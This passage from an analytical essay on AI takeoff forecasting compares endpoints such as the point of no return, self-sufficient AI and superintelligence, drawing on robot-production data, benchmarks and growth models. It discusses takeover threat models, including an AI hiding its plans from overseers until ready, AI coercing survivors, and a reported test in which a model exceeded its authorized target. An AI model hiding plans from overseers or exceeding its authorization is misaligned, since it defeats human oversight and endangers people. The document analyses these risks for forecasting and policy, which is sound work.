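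Tesla's experience suggests that both problems are real. The company blames hands, durability and AI for the delay to its humanoid robot, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

Lee considers durability, energy use and the cost of repairs just as serious. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a robot may need a new elbow motor after a week. One dexterous robot hand costs over $6,000 and lasts six weeks, according to 时代财经's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), a Chinese business report. Replacing both hands every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year.

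If people were gone, the cost in labor would matter more than the price. Suppose a robot lasts for a time *L* and the AI population needs a share *s* of its work for power, chips and everything else. Let *W* be the robot time that it takes to build a replacement, from mining to final assembly. The number of robots can grow only if

*L* × (1 − *s*) > *W*

If half of each robot's time goes to other work and a replacement takes ten weeks to build, a robot that lasts six weeks has only three weeks for building. It completes less than a third of a replacement, so the population dies out. A robot that lasts two years has 52 weeks for building and can make five replacements. Self-sufficiency is therefore stricter than what Cotra calls adequacy, which requires only that machines can produce something by themselves.

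Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots could make up for clumsy hands, perhaps if someone redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

### Whether production has started to take off

Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. He replied that costs do fall predictably once mass production begins, but that nobody can predict how long it will take to make a robot reliable. Ten years ago, he said, Waymo's self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations, and it was very hard to say when they would reach 99.99%. He also described a company whose simple delivery robots had seemed about to spread everywhere six years earlier. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Brooks similarly argues that getting something to work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than getting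 it to work at first.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that matches the human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Cotra's extrapolation would give a similar time. The market research firm IDC counted almost 25,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, and forecasts more than 750,000 a year by 2030, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). If about 50,000 ship in 2026, the forecast implies that shipments will roughly double every year. At that rate, the total number of robots would pass 100 million at the end of 2036 and a billion in 2040 if none wore out.

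The two therefore disagree mainly about whether today's robots count as the start of the trend. Most of these robots don't yet do ordinary work. In the same IDC data, 69% went to research and education, performances, and government centers that collect training data, though down from 84% in 2025.

Even the number of robots is uncertain. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives one worldwide estimate of 19,100 shipped in the first half of 2026, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. If shipments double every year, a twofold error changes the date by only one year, whereas robots that wear out in weeks would change it much more.

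### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asked his listeners to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks it might take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a certain fault. AI might have the same trouble restarting the factories without these workers.

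Cotra replied that companies would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable, and that AI may also become so good at learning that it could start out doing the work badly and improve by trial and error. Lee questioned how profitable this would be, since factories have probably automated most of their routine tasks already, and replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries without necessarily producing chips much faster. Cotra answered that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects, so there will be strong pressure to build more factories and find a way to run them.

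Lee's thought experiment is a little unfair to AI because it imagines people who have never worked in a chip factory, whereas AI might have spent years working beside the experts. But Cotra's first reply covers only the most profitable work. Collier pointed out that chips and power depend on thousands of other products whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those, so the argument again depends on how good the robots will be.

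Robots may not be the only route to self-sufficiency. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee finds it plausible that this would take decades. If it happened quickly, counting humanoid robots would give no warning.

### How many people AI still needs

Cotra expects weaker versions of the endpoint to matter more for policy. One could ask how many people it takes to sustain an AI population of a given size, and whether they need expertise or can follow the AI's instructions. The AI population is fully self-sufficient when that number is zero. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which is about machine industry in space, also treats dependence on people as something that can decline in stages.

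In the debate, Cotra suggested that AI could run a society by directing a thousand unskilled people through cameras and earpieces. Lee agreed that this approach could work a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. If a thousand bodies were enough, he said, the AI could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them. Cotra said she meant a thousand or so people alongside millions of robots. Lee still doubted that so few people would be enough, because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world. Even if a robot did 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest.

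Cotra guesses that AI now depends on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number changes. An AI that needed a million workers would have to control something like a state, but one that needed a thousand might find enough volunteers, or coerce enough people, to survive after killing almost everyone else.

The count of people needed has to assume a fixed number of AIs, because the industry's total workforce may grow even as each AI needs fewer people. CSIS's *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge* estimates that if demand is high, the United States will have to expand its apprenticeship programs by at least 50% by 2030 to supply enough skilled tradespeople.

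### What would favor each forecast

Cotra and Lee broadly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years.

| What to watch | Would favor Cotra | Would favor Lee |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hands | Steady improvement in dexterity | Little progress, even with heavy spending |
| Cost and repair | Robots that are cheap and run for years | Robots that keep going back to the factory |
| Robot control | Robots that cope with more unfamiliar situations | Stagnation |
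| Humanoid production | Rapid growth, with robots replacing workers | Few humanoids, even as other robots improve |
| Chip and power production | Machines take over one task after another | People still do the last few percent |

Lee and Cotra give different weight to humanoid robots. Lee expects companies to prefer specialized machines that do 95% to 99% of a job and to hire a person for the rest, so he would take a lack of humanoids as a sign that people remain essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* partly supports her view, predicting that humanoids will be most useful early on, while equipment is still designed for people, and that specialized robots will be more efficient later.

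The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Robot production is growing quickly, as Cotra's forecast requires, but problems with the robots' hands and reliability are holding it back, as Lee would expect. The Information's *Tesla’s Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reports that Tesla increased production of its robot about tenfold within months but still struggled to make it reliably. Cotra's forecast depends on how fast robots would improve if much more capable AI designed them. Lee's examples provide little evidence about this because they come from a period when people did nearly all the engineering.

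### A period when nobody could tell

Cotra expects a time when nobody is sure whether self-sufficient AI exists. AI would do most of the research and many robots would be at work, but people would still do a few jobs. It wouldn't be clear whether the AI could replace those people or would fail without them.

Companies could learn something by leaving one factory unstaffed for a month, but the factory would still get its power, chemicals and spare parts from places where people worked. Only removing people from the entire supply chain for years would show whether AI could sustain itself without humans, and companies have as little reason to run that test as to stop their human AI researchers from working.

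The AI might be just as uncertain, and its caution could protect people during this period. But a government that relied on this caution would be trusting the AI to judge its own abilities correctly.

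## Why strategists prefer these endpoints to benchmarks and growth figures

Nobody can look up whether AI has reached any of the endpoints described so far. Anyone can look up a benchmark score, and governments publish growth figures every few months. Many people who plan for powerful AI prefer the harder endpoints anyway, and their argument has four steps:

1. People forecast a takeoff to find out how long they have to act.
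2. That time ends when they lose the power to act.
3. Benchmark scores and growth rates are only loosely connected to that loss.
4. The endpoint should therefore be the loss itself.

This argument fits the point of no return best, because that endpoint is defined in terms of the loss. It fits the other endpoints only as far as they cause or signal such a loss.

The claim about why people forecast is true of only some forecasters. Pension fund managers want to know about growth for its own sake, and a translator considering retraining wants to know what clients will accept from a machine. Cotra writes that people should forecast different milestones for different purposes, and hers is to find out whether AI could take over the world. The argument therefore applies to people who want to prevent a disaster, but it is not a reason for economists to stop measuring output.

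Plans take time to carry out, so the latest useful date to start one is the point of no return, when people lose the power to change the outcome, minus the length of the plan. This makes the loss of power more important to forecast, because every such deadline depends on it.

Most of the disagreement is about how closely scores and growth track the loss of power.

### What a saturated benchmark shows

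In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of original mathematics problems made with help from more than 60 mathematicians. It did so because models were getting too good at older tests. The leading models solved less than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. These were written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers, who each spent weeks on a small piece of research and condensed it into a question with a checkable answer. The best score was about 5%, and Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

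Epoch declared FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, after 14 months, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model. Epoch's newer test consists of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a model has to write a complete proof for each that a computer can check. Astra solved two, or about 3%.

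A score only places a model relative to the problems in the test, so the choice of benchmark can determine whether the takeoff seems to be over. In September, someone who had chosen Tier 4 as the endpoint would have said that it was over, while someone who had chosen the Erdős problems would have said of the same model that it had hardly begun.

It is also hard to tell from a mathematics score how much power people have lost. The two may be somewhat related, since better mathematics may help AI improve itself or break into computers. But *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, also describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorized target when its task is difficult or impossible. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. If that result holds outside OpenAI's test, the model that was better at mathematics was also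 easier to control.

GDPval looks more promising as a guide. OpenAI built it from realistic work tasks across the American economy, with the help of hundreds of experts. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) suggests that if any benchmark could give early warning of automation, it would be this one. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it soon after its release, but AI's economic effects remained muted. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), likewise found that AI's effect on overall productivity still appeared small and that most firms used AI lightly or not at all.

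Epoch AI attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are chosen. Researchers want to run benchmarks quickly and often, so they choose self-contained tasks with clear boundaries, but most jobs include a lot of work that isn't like that. An Epoch employee tested this in February 2026 by giving AI agents three tasks from his own job. One was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch's website, which usually took him two hours. One agent struggled to copy and paste, and another transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

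The trial was better evidence against GDPval than the muted growth figures were, though AI agents have improved since then. GDPval failed to predict what would happen to the economy, but if output is a poor guide to people's power to act, as Kokotajlo argues, the benchmark may still be a good one. AI could be as capable as GDPval suggests, and dangerous for that reason, years before companies reorganize around it. The invented footnotes count against the benchmark more directly, because an agent that can't finish a two-hour clerical job would also have trouble carrying out a long plan to gain power.

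Benchmark gains do predict faster growth in use, according to OpenAI research from December 2026 summarized by Newsroom America. Between April and November, the average active business user's weekly requests to OpenAI's most advanced models rose 3.5-fold. This is useful to a company selling AI, but requests can vary in size from a spelling check to a month of research.

### Two definitions based on growth

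In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed using world output, the value of everything the world produces in a year, to describe the speed of a takeoff. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in one year. AI Impacts quotes a companion condition, that output will double in eight years before it doubles in two. At 3% growth the world economy takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

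Christiano's output criterion doesn't require anyone to define human-level AI or superintelligence. He chose output because he expected it to be a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

A "slow" takeoff can still be very abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, from the forum LessWrong, uses a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. In the table, AI output triples every year and human output stays at 100.

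| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 100 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 100 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles between year 0 and year 4, and any ordinary growth in what people produce would take it past double. This takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though an economist in year 1 would see nothing unusual and the economy doubles within a single year four years later. If AI's output grew tenfold each year instead, the takeoff would count as fast, because AI would have added only about an eighth to total output when the first one-year doubling began.

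Cotra's older definition of transformative AI also uses growth. It refers to software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Starting from 3%, that means growth of 30% a year, which doubles output in less than three years. Slow adoption doesn't delay this milestone, because the definition measures a capability by the growth it would produce. Christiano's criterion depends on what the economy actually does, so objections about slow adoption weaken it much more.

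Those objections have become stronger now that AI is highly capable. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. For that to happen, they argue, all of these things would have to be true:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
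- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI produces.
- Firms have buyers for the extra output and invest in making it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

The condition about spending is the least obvious. If AI made half of the things people buy ten times cheaper, the total cost of what they buy would fall by 45%. If AI made the same half ten thousand times cheaper, the total would fall by 50%. The further thousandfold improvement in AI would hardly lower the total, because people would already be spending nearly all their money on the other half.

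Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) are more open to rapid growth in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and output grows by 15% a year. Even at that rate, output would take about five years to double, so a country could go through all of this without meeting Christiano's measure, a doubling in four years.

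### How people could lose power before growth speeds up

Slow growth would matter less if people's power to act lasted until growth picked up. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that it may well not. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of what AI can do, but each would need its own set of abilities and each would follow after its own delay. The point of no return comes first if

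*a*(power) + *d*(power) < *a*(growth) + *d*(growth)

where *a* is the date on which AI gains the necessary abilities and *d* is the delay before they have their effect. Suppose AI can transform the economy by 2030, but it takes five years to build the factories and change the laws. Suppose also that AI can sideline its opponents only from 2032 but needs just one year to do it. People would then pass the point of no return in 2033, two years before growth picks up, even though the economically useful abilities came first.

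Kokotajlo also accepts that growth might speed up years before the point of no return. He argues that the two dates need not be close, so anyone who uses growth as a guide to the point of no return has to explain why they would be.

If all the important abilities arrive at about the same time, Kokotajlo argues, AI will go very quickly from being able to do little of importance to being able to do everything, and growth figures will come too late to help. If the abilities arrive separately, those that matter for power could come before or after those that matter for growth. This is a good argument that growth is unreliable, but it doesn't show that growth usually comes late.

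Kokotajlo relies on scenarios for that. The best supported one involves delay, because new products need testing, factories and customers, and they have to compete with established companies that have already paid for their equipment. A war or a political campaign can be over sooner, and he points out that Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. In reply, the researcher Matthew Barnett cites work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies such as the steam engine and the computer, which suggests that growth may fall at first while firms pay to adjust. Output could therefore slump in the early years of a takeoff.

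In another scenario, the AI is expensive, as the first systems with a new ability tend to be. An AI that cost $10,000 per hour of thought would be too expensive to replace an accountant, but a government could run ten copies around the clock for less than $900 million a year and use them to plan a war. This scenario seems less likely than it did in 2020, because the AI now on sale is usually far cheaper than a person at the work it can do.

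Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI for themselves instead of selling it, and then little of its ability would show up in economic output. A private company would struggle to afford this for long because it has to pay for its chips, but a state might not.

Finally, AI might speed up research so much that each product becomes obsolete before it is widely used. By the time the first generation had noticeably raised growth, a much later one might already be able to cause a point of no return. Unlike the other scenarios, this one requires research to keep accelerating.

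### Whether weaker AI would show up in output first

Christiano's criterion assumes that slightly weaker AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already have nearly as large an effect on growth and military strength. In an online debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky agrees that weaker systems will come first but denies that they will have nearly as much effect (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He expects the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone.

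He gives two main reasons. One is that rules and officials keep new technology out of the economy. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day adds almost nothing to output, because design takes little of the total time. The other is that a small gain in ability can completely change what an AI does. An AI that can hide only 95% of its plans from the people running it does nothing, because they would catch it. Once it can hide all of them, it acts, so a smooth rise in ability can lead suddenly to disaster.

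The point about hiding is persuasive only if the AI wants to take over and can tell when it is ready. Rules and officials would slow the economic effects of any AI, whatever its goals. This delay and the evidence on adoption make Christiano's idea doubtful as a general rule.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expects growth to speed up first, because he thinks AI products will take much less time to develop than earlier products did. Companies could then use each generation widely in the months or years before a much better one replaced it. This seems more plausible for software, which a company can update overnight, than for hospitals or power plants.

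### The precedent of European conquest

Kokotajlo also uses the European conquests as evidence about growth. In the estimates he relies on, world output in 1700 was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth picked up substantially around 1850. But by 1700, European empires already controlled much of the world, including many African and Asian coastal kingdoms that they didn't formally rule.

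If the point of no return for the conquered peoples had passed by 1700, it preceded the jump in growth by about 150 years. Christiano has compared a slow AI takeoff to an Industrial Revolution that runs 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, 150 years shrinks to between 18 months and 15 years.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, partly because most of India and the interior of Africa came under European rule only after 1700. Growth in the conquering countries may also have sped up earlier than growth in the world as a whole. Britain's population, a rough guide to the size of its economy at the time, grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by about 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700. Someone in 1700 might therefore have seen a warning in Britain's growth that was absent from world output.

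The case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Kokotajlo's. Power can shift before *world* output does, but the economy of whoever is gaining it may already be growing unusually fast.

### Three objections

That conclusion bears on an objection Kokotajlo considers, that major commercial uses of AI would surely come before the point of no return, so one could watch the value of AI companies. He sensibly concedes that the market value of the leading projects would be a significantly better guide than world output. Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output, even though the effect on national productivity is small. People can no longer cite the lack of such companies as a sign that powerful AI is far away, as they could in 2020.

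Share prices are also a flawed measure. A secret state project has none, and a company's share price depends on interest rates and on how much competition will reduce its profits. It might also fall if investors thought the government would seize the company.

A second objection is that output is concrete and easy to measure, and that any substitute will also be imperfect. Kokotajlo replies that it is better to work on making the right definition precise than to have a precise definition of the wrong thing. That is a good answer to what an endpoint should mean, but it doesn't tell a government what to monitor next month. One can define the end of a takeoff as the loss of power and still track output, company revenue and test scores as proxies, as long as nobody takes little change in them as proof that there is plenty of time.

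The last objection is that there are far more ways for AI to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that noticeably faster growth, which he puts at 9% a year or more, requires AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks that by then AI could probably also do the tasks needed for at least one route to the point of no return.

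The first half of this answer holds. Growth adds up contributions from the whole economy, so many kinds of work have to change to raise it much, whereas one successful route is enough for people to lose power. The figure of 30% also looks reasonable next to Korinek and colleagues' scenario, in which automating almost half of cognitive work brings 15% growth. The second half is a guess, because nobody knows whether the skills for gaining power would be among the first 30% of tasks that AI automates or among the last. Epoch AI found that the tasks its employee considered hardest weren't always the hardest for AI, which suggests that intuition is a poor guide to the order.

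### Disagreements that vague words hide

Cotra prefers endpoints defined by consequences because she thinks people read phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" in very different ways without noticing. When the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, she disagreed, partly because it couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. But she didn't think the argument was worth having, since the two sides could agree on everything the model did and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

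She would rather ask when self-sufficient AI will exist, and she thinks it will more likely than not be within ten years. She expects many people who say AGI is already here to find that absurd. If they do, she and they have a real disagreement about the next ten years, which the word "AGI" had obscured.

Consequences make better endpoints when they are concrete, but some are no more concrete than the phrase "virtually all." Cotra considered forecasting whether AI systems could take over the world if they worked together. She decided against it because people don't agree on what counts as a takeover. People could also disagree about what counts as "most of our ability" in the definition of the point of no return. Self-sufficient AI is easier to picture, but it may arrive long after people have lost control. Someone who wants an endpoint that is both clear and relevant to decisions may have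 to compromise on both, as Cotra does.

### What capability definitions do better

Researchers who keep to capability definitions have good practical reasons, since they can often extrapolate a capability from past measurements. When an Epoch employee forecast how soon AI could rebuild a complicated interactive web page, he could start from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks AI can complete. METR's figures are 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, but they have been growing at about the same rate, so a forecaster can adjust for the difference. He had no such trend for writing a good article and had to rely on intuition. No comparable series exists for how much power people have left.

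Developers can also test a capability before they release a model, when it is still easy to change course. Once a consequence is visible, that may be hard or impossible. The test has to be well specified, though. In October 2026 the news site EconoTimes reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on a set of puzzles under one test setup and 99.9% under another.

The most important advantage of capability measures is that people who disagree about politics can still agree on them. To date the point of no return, researchers have to judge which laws a parliament would pass and whether rival states would keep a bargain. Two researchers with opposite views on those questions can still agree on whether a model does a programmer's job, and each can then add a theory of what follows. Korinek and colleagues do this by running different paths of AI capability through one economic model to calculate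 growth, wages and unemployment. If they had started from a single forecast of the consequences, nobody could have separated their view of AI from their view of the economy.

Choosing a threshold, however, still requires a theory of consequences. AI Futures Project sets its threshold at 95% of remote jobs, and Davidson sets his at 100% of cognitive tasks. Nothing about AI makes either number special. Davidson's threshold is a useful endpoint mainly because AI that capable could very probably disempower humanity, and a reader who doubts that has little reason to care when AI will reach it.

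## How the choice of endpoint changes the length of a takeoff

People who agree on everything that happens in a takeoff can still disagree about how long it lasted, because they choose different endpoints. A hypothetical takeoff shows how large the difference in length can be.

### One history, five answers

In month 0 a company finishes training the first human-level AI. A rival copies most of its methods and never falls more than a few weeks behind. Both sell their AI as fast as they can, and by month 4 so many businesses and ministries rely on it that no government can still pass a law strong enough to remove most of the danger. In month 12 the leading company's newest system passes a capability test for superintelligence. Offices change more slowly because of contracts, licensing rules and clients who want to deal with a person, so the last human accountants and lawyers don't stop working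 until month 60. By month 96 robots run every mine, power plant and chip factory without people.

| Endpoint | When it arrives | Length of the takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Superintelligence, by a capability test | Month 12 | 1 year |
| Full automation in practice | Month 60 | 5 years |
| Self-sufficient AI | Month 96 | 8 years |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Never, because the rival stays close | No end |

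The longest finite takeoff length is 24 times the shortest, although the events are the same. Bostrom's categories would not show this difference, because takeoffs of four months and eight years both count as moderate.

People who plan around the length of a takeoff need to know which endpoint it was measured to. Suppose diplomats hear that the takeoff will last five years, and in month 0 they begin negotiating a treaty that will take three years to complete. They expect to finish two years before the takeoff ends, but the point of no return comes in month 4, 32 months before they finish. An electrician who hears that the takeoff will last four months might make the opposite mistake and rush to change careers, although robots won't be able to do all physical work for another eight years.

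The choice of starting point matters most for the early endpoints. If historians dated the start a year earlier, when AI could write most software, the time to the point of no return would quadruple, from 4 months to 16, while the time to self-sufficient AI would grow by only an eighth, from 96 months to 108.

An endpoint that may never be reached is a problem for forecasters who use averages. If there is a 30% chance that nobody ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, the average length of the takeoff is infinite, however soon the advantage comes in the other 70% of cases. The median is still finite as long as the chance of "never" is below 50%.

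### When the point of no return comes first

Now change one assumption. AI that is still below human level at most work is already very good at persuasion, and the companies that sell it use it to defeat every serious proposal for regulation. The point of no return falls six months before human-level AI, and everything else happens as before. The length is then

date of endpoint − date of human-level AI = −6 − 0 = −6 months

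The point of no return came six months before this takeoff began, so it can't mark the takeoff's end. AI still goes from human level to superintelligence in a year, but people can do little about it.

The number is still useful as a gap between two dates. A positive gap is the time people have left to act once human-level AI exists, and a negative gap is how long before then they lost most of their chance. A government that waited for human-level AI before acting would have four months in the first history and would be six months too late in the second.

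The gap doesn't measure speed, though. AI could be improving at the same rate whether the gap is 4, −6 or −60 months, with only the politics different, yet −60 months would count as the fastest takeoff because a shorter takeoff is normally a faster one. Averaging gaps can also be misleading. A forecaster who thinks gaps of 4 months and −6 months are equally likely would report an average of −1 month, which matches neither. A more informative forecast would give the probability that the point of no return comes first, and the length of the gap if it doesn't.

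Superintelligence can't arrive before human-level AI, because an AI that beats the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks has already reached human level. But an endpoint defined by its consequences could come before human-level AI. A state could gain a decisive strategic advantage from fairly weak AI if its rivals had none. Even self-sufficient AI could in principle come first, if a network of machines learned to mine, manufacture and repair but still lacked other human skills, such as practicing law.

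### Which endpoints imply which others

If one endpoint implies another, the implied one can't come later, so a forecaster who gives a date for the first also gives a latest date for the second. Few such implications hold among these endpoints, and those that do need qualifications.

| If this is true | Must this be true? | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| AI is superintelligent | AI can do all mental work: almost | "Virtually all" tasks leaves room for exceptions, and chips may be too scarce for AI to do all the work at once. |
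| AI does all mental work | AI can do it as well as people: not quite | A publisher might replace its translators with an AI that translates worse but costs almost nothing. |
| AI can do all mental work | AI does all of it: no | The law may require human judges. |
| AI can do all mental work | AI is superintelligent: no | An AI might equal professionals at everything and surpass the best of them at nothing. |
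| AI is superintelligent | Someone has a decisive strategic advantage: no | The rival in the invented history stays a few weeks behind. |
| Someone has a decisive strategic advantage | AI is superintelligent: no | A state with modest AI might be able to disarm rivals that have none. |
| AI does all mental work | AI is self-sufficient: no | People may still mine the copper. |
| AI is self-sufficient | AI does all mental work: no | People may keep their office jobs although the machines could manage without them. |
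| AI is self-sufficient | The point of no return has passed: no | The machines may still shut down whenever people tell them to. |
| The point of no return has passed | AI is superintelligent: no | AI might stall at human level after becoming too entrenched for anyone to remove. |

Whether a decisive strategic advantage implies a point of no return depends on who holds the advantage. A state might use it to make AI safer. If an AI with unintended goals holds it, the point of no return has almost certainly passed, because the AI could block any policy it disliked.

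Someone who predicts superintelligence by 2030 is therefore predicting that AI will be able to do nearly all mental work by then. The prediction does not cover anything else, including whether people will still have any power to change course.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The most detailed public forecasts of a takeoff's length come from the AI Futures Project, which measures it from the Automated Coder milestone to superintelligence. In the group's December 2025 forecast, Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that this would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three. The group's model had produced 26% and 43% with Lifland's settings. Lifland raised these figures mainly because the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy.

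The length of a takeoff depends heavily on "research taste," the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Once AI does all the coding, making it even faster helps less and less, because experiments have to wait for chips. Further gains have to come from better experiments. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's effect on research take 20% longer than the one before. In the older model behind the *AI 2027* scenario, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months under the newer assumption and about 8 months under the older one.

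*AI 2027* fitted the whole takeoff into one year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further.

In the April revision, the AI Futures Project's medians for TED-AI, an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved about a year and a half earlier. Its medians for Automated Coder moved by roughly the same amount, so the length of the takeoff changed little.

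In August the AI Futures Project added a missing delay to its takeoff simulations. A company that discovers a better training method has to train a new model before it benefits, and leaving out that time had made takeoffs look too fast. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, also set a minimum of six months from Automated Coder to TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unforeseen delays.

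The latest revision, published on 10 November, is much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and calculate that AI itself is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. A company with such an AI would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance of TED-AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

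Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4%. A model whose forecast for the present was so far off may also be wrong about 2027. Lifland and colleagues checked it with simpler methods, which put the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods use Anthropic's data or what staff report about their own productivity, so they could all be wrong for the same reason.

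### One word for three milestones

The November revision's percentages are for TED-AI, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes the revision as a prediction of superintelligence in 2027. The group's own definition of superintelligence requires a large margin over the best experts, so a forecaster could expect TED-AI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2029. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) applies the word to the Superhuman AI Researcher as well. In less than two weeks, three commentaries on the same evidence had used "superintelligence" for three different milestones.

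Mowshowitz lists six things that people may be counting down to, including an AI with particular abilities, an effect on the physical world, the point of no return and everyone's death. His forecasts differ by endpoint. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little below 50%, but considers it unlikely, though realistically possible, that the point of no return will come that year.

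Tadepalli's main objection doesn't depend on the wording. Many people who expect a long takeoff think that AI will automate AI research well before it matches experts in other fields, because it will still need data that can only come from those fields. METR studied the speed of AI research, so its report can't show whether they are right. Two people could both expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and still disagree by ten years about when TED-AI will arrive.

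Tadepalli also doubts that AI is speeding up research as much as the November revision assumes. If AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times faster, the figure used in one calculation, the company should rather lose 98% of them than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back to an older model, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. A comparison with no AI would show a larger effect, but the gap between 1.3 and seven is still very large.

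### Cotra's two kinds of automation

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show how much the choice of endpoint can change one person's estimate of a takeoff's length. On Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she expects AI research to reach adequacy, the point at which AI could make some progress without people, within a couple of years. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy, the point at which people only get in the way, within another year. On these estimates, AI research would take about three years to go from adequacy to supremacy, which it would reach around 2031.

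AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants, comes later. Cotra expects the AI that emerges from automated research to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. After that, progress would mostly depend on how quickly companies could install AI and build enough robots for it to control. Supremacy in production goes well beyond bare self-sufficiency. She thinks AI could easily take over the world by then, because every country would depend on a fully automated military.

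*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) considers self-sufficiency plausible within five to ten years. If AI reaches adequacy in AI research in 2028, supremacy in AI research in 2031 and self-sufficiency in 2036, a takeoff measured from adequacy lasts eight years if it ends at self-sufficiency but only three if it ends at supremacy.

### What remains once the endpoint is fixed

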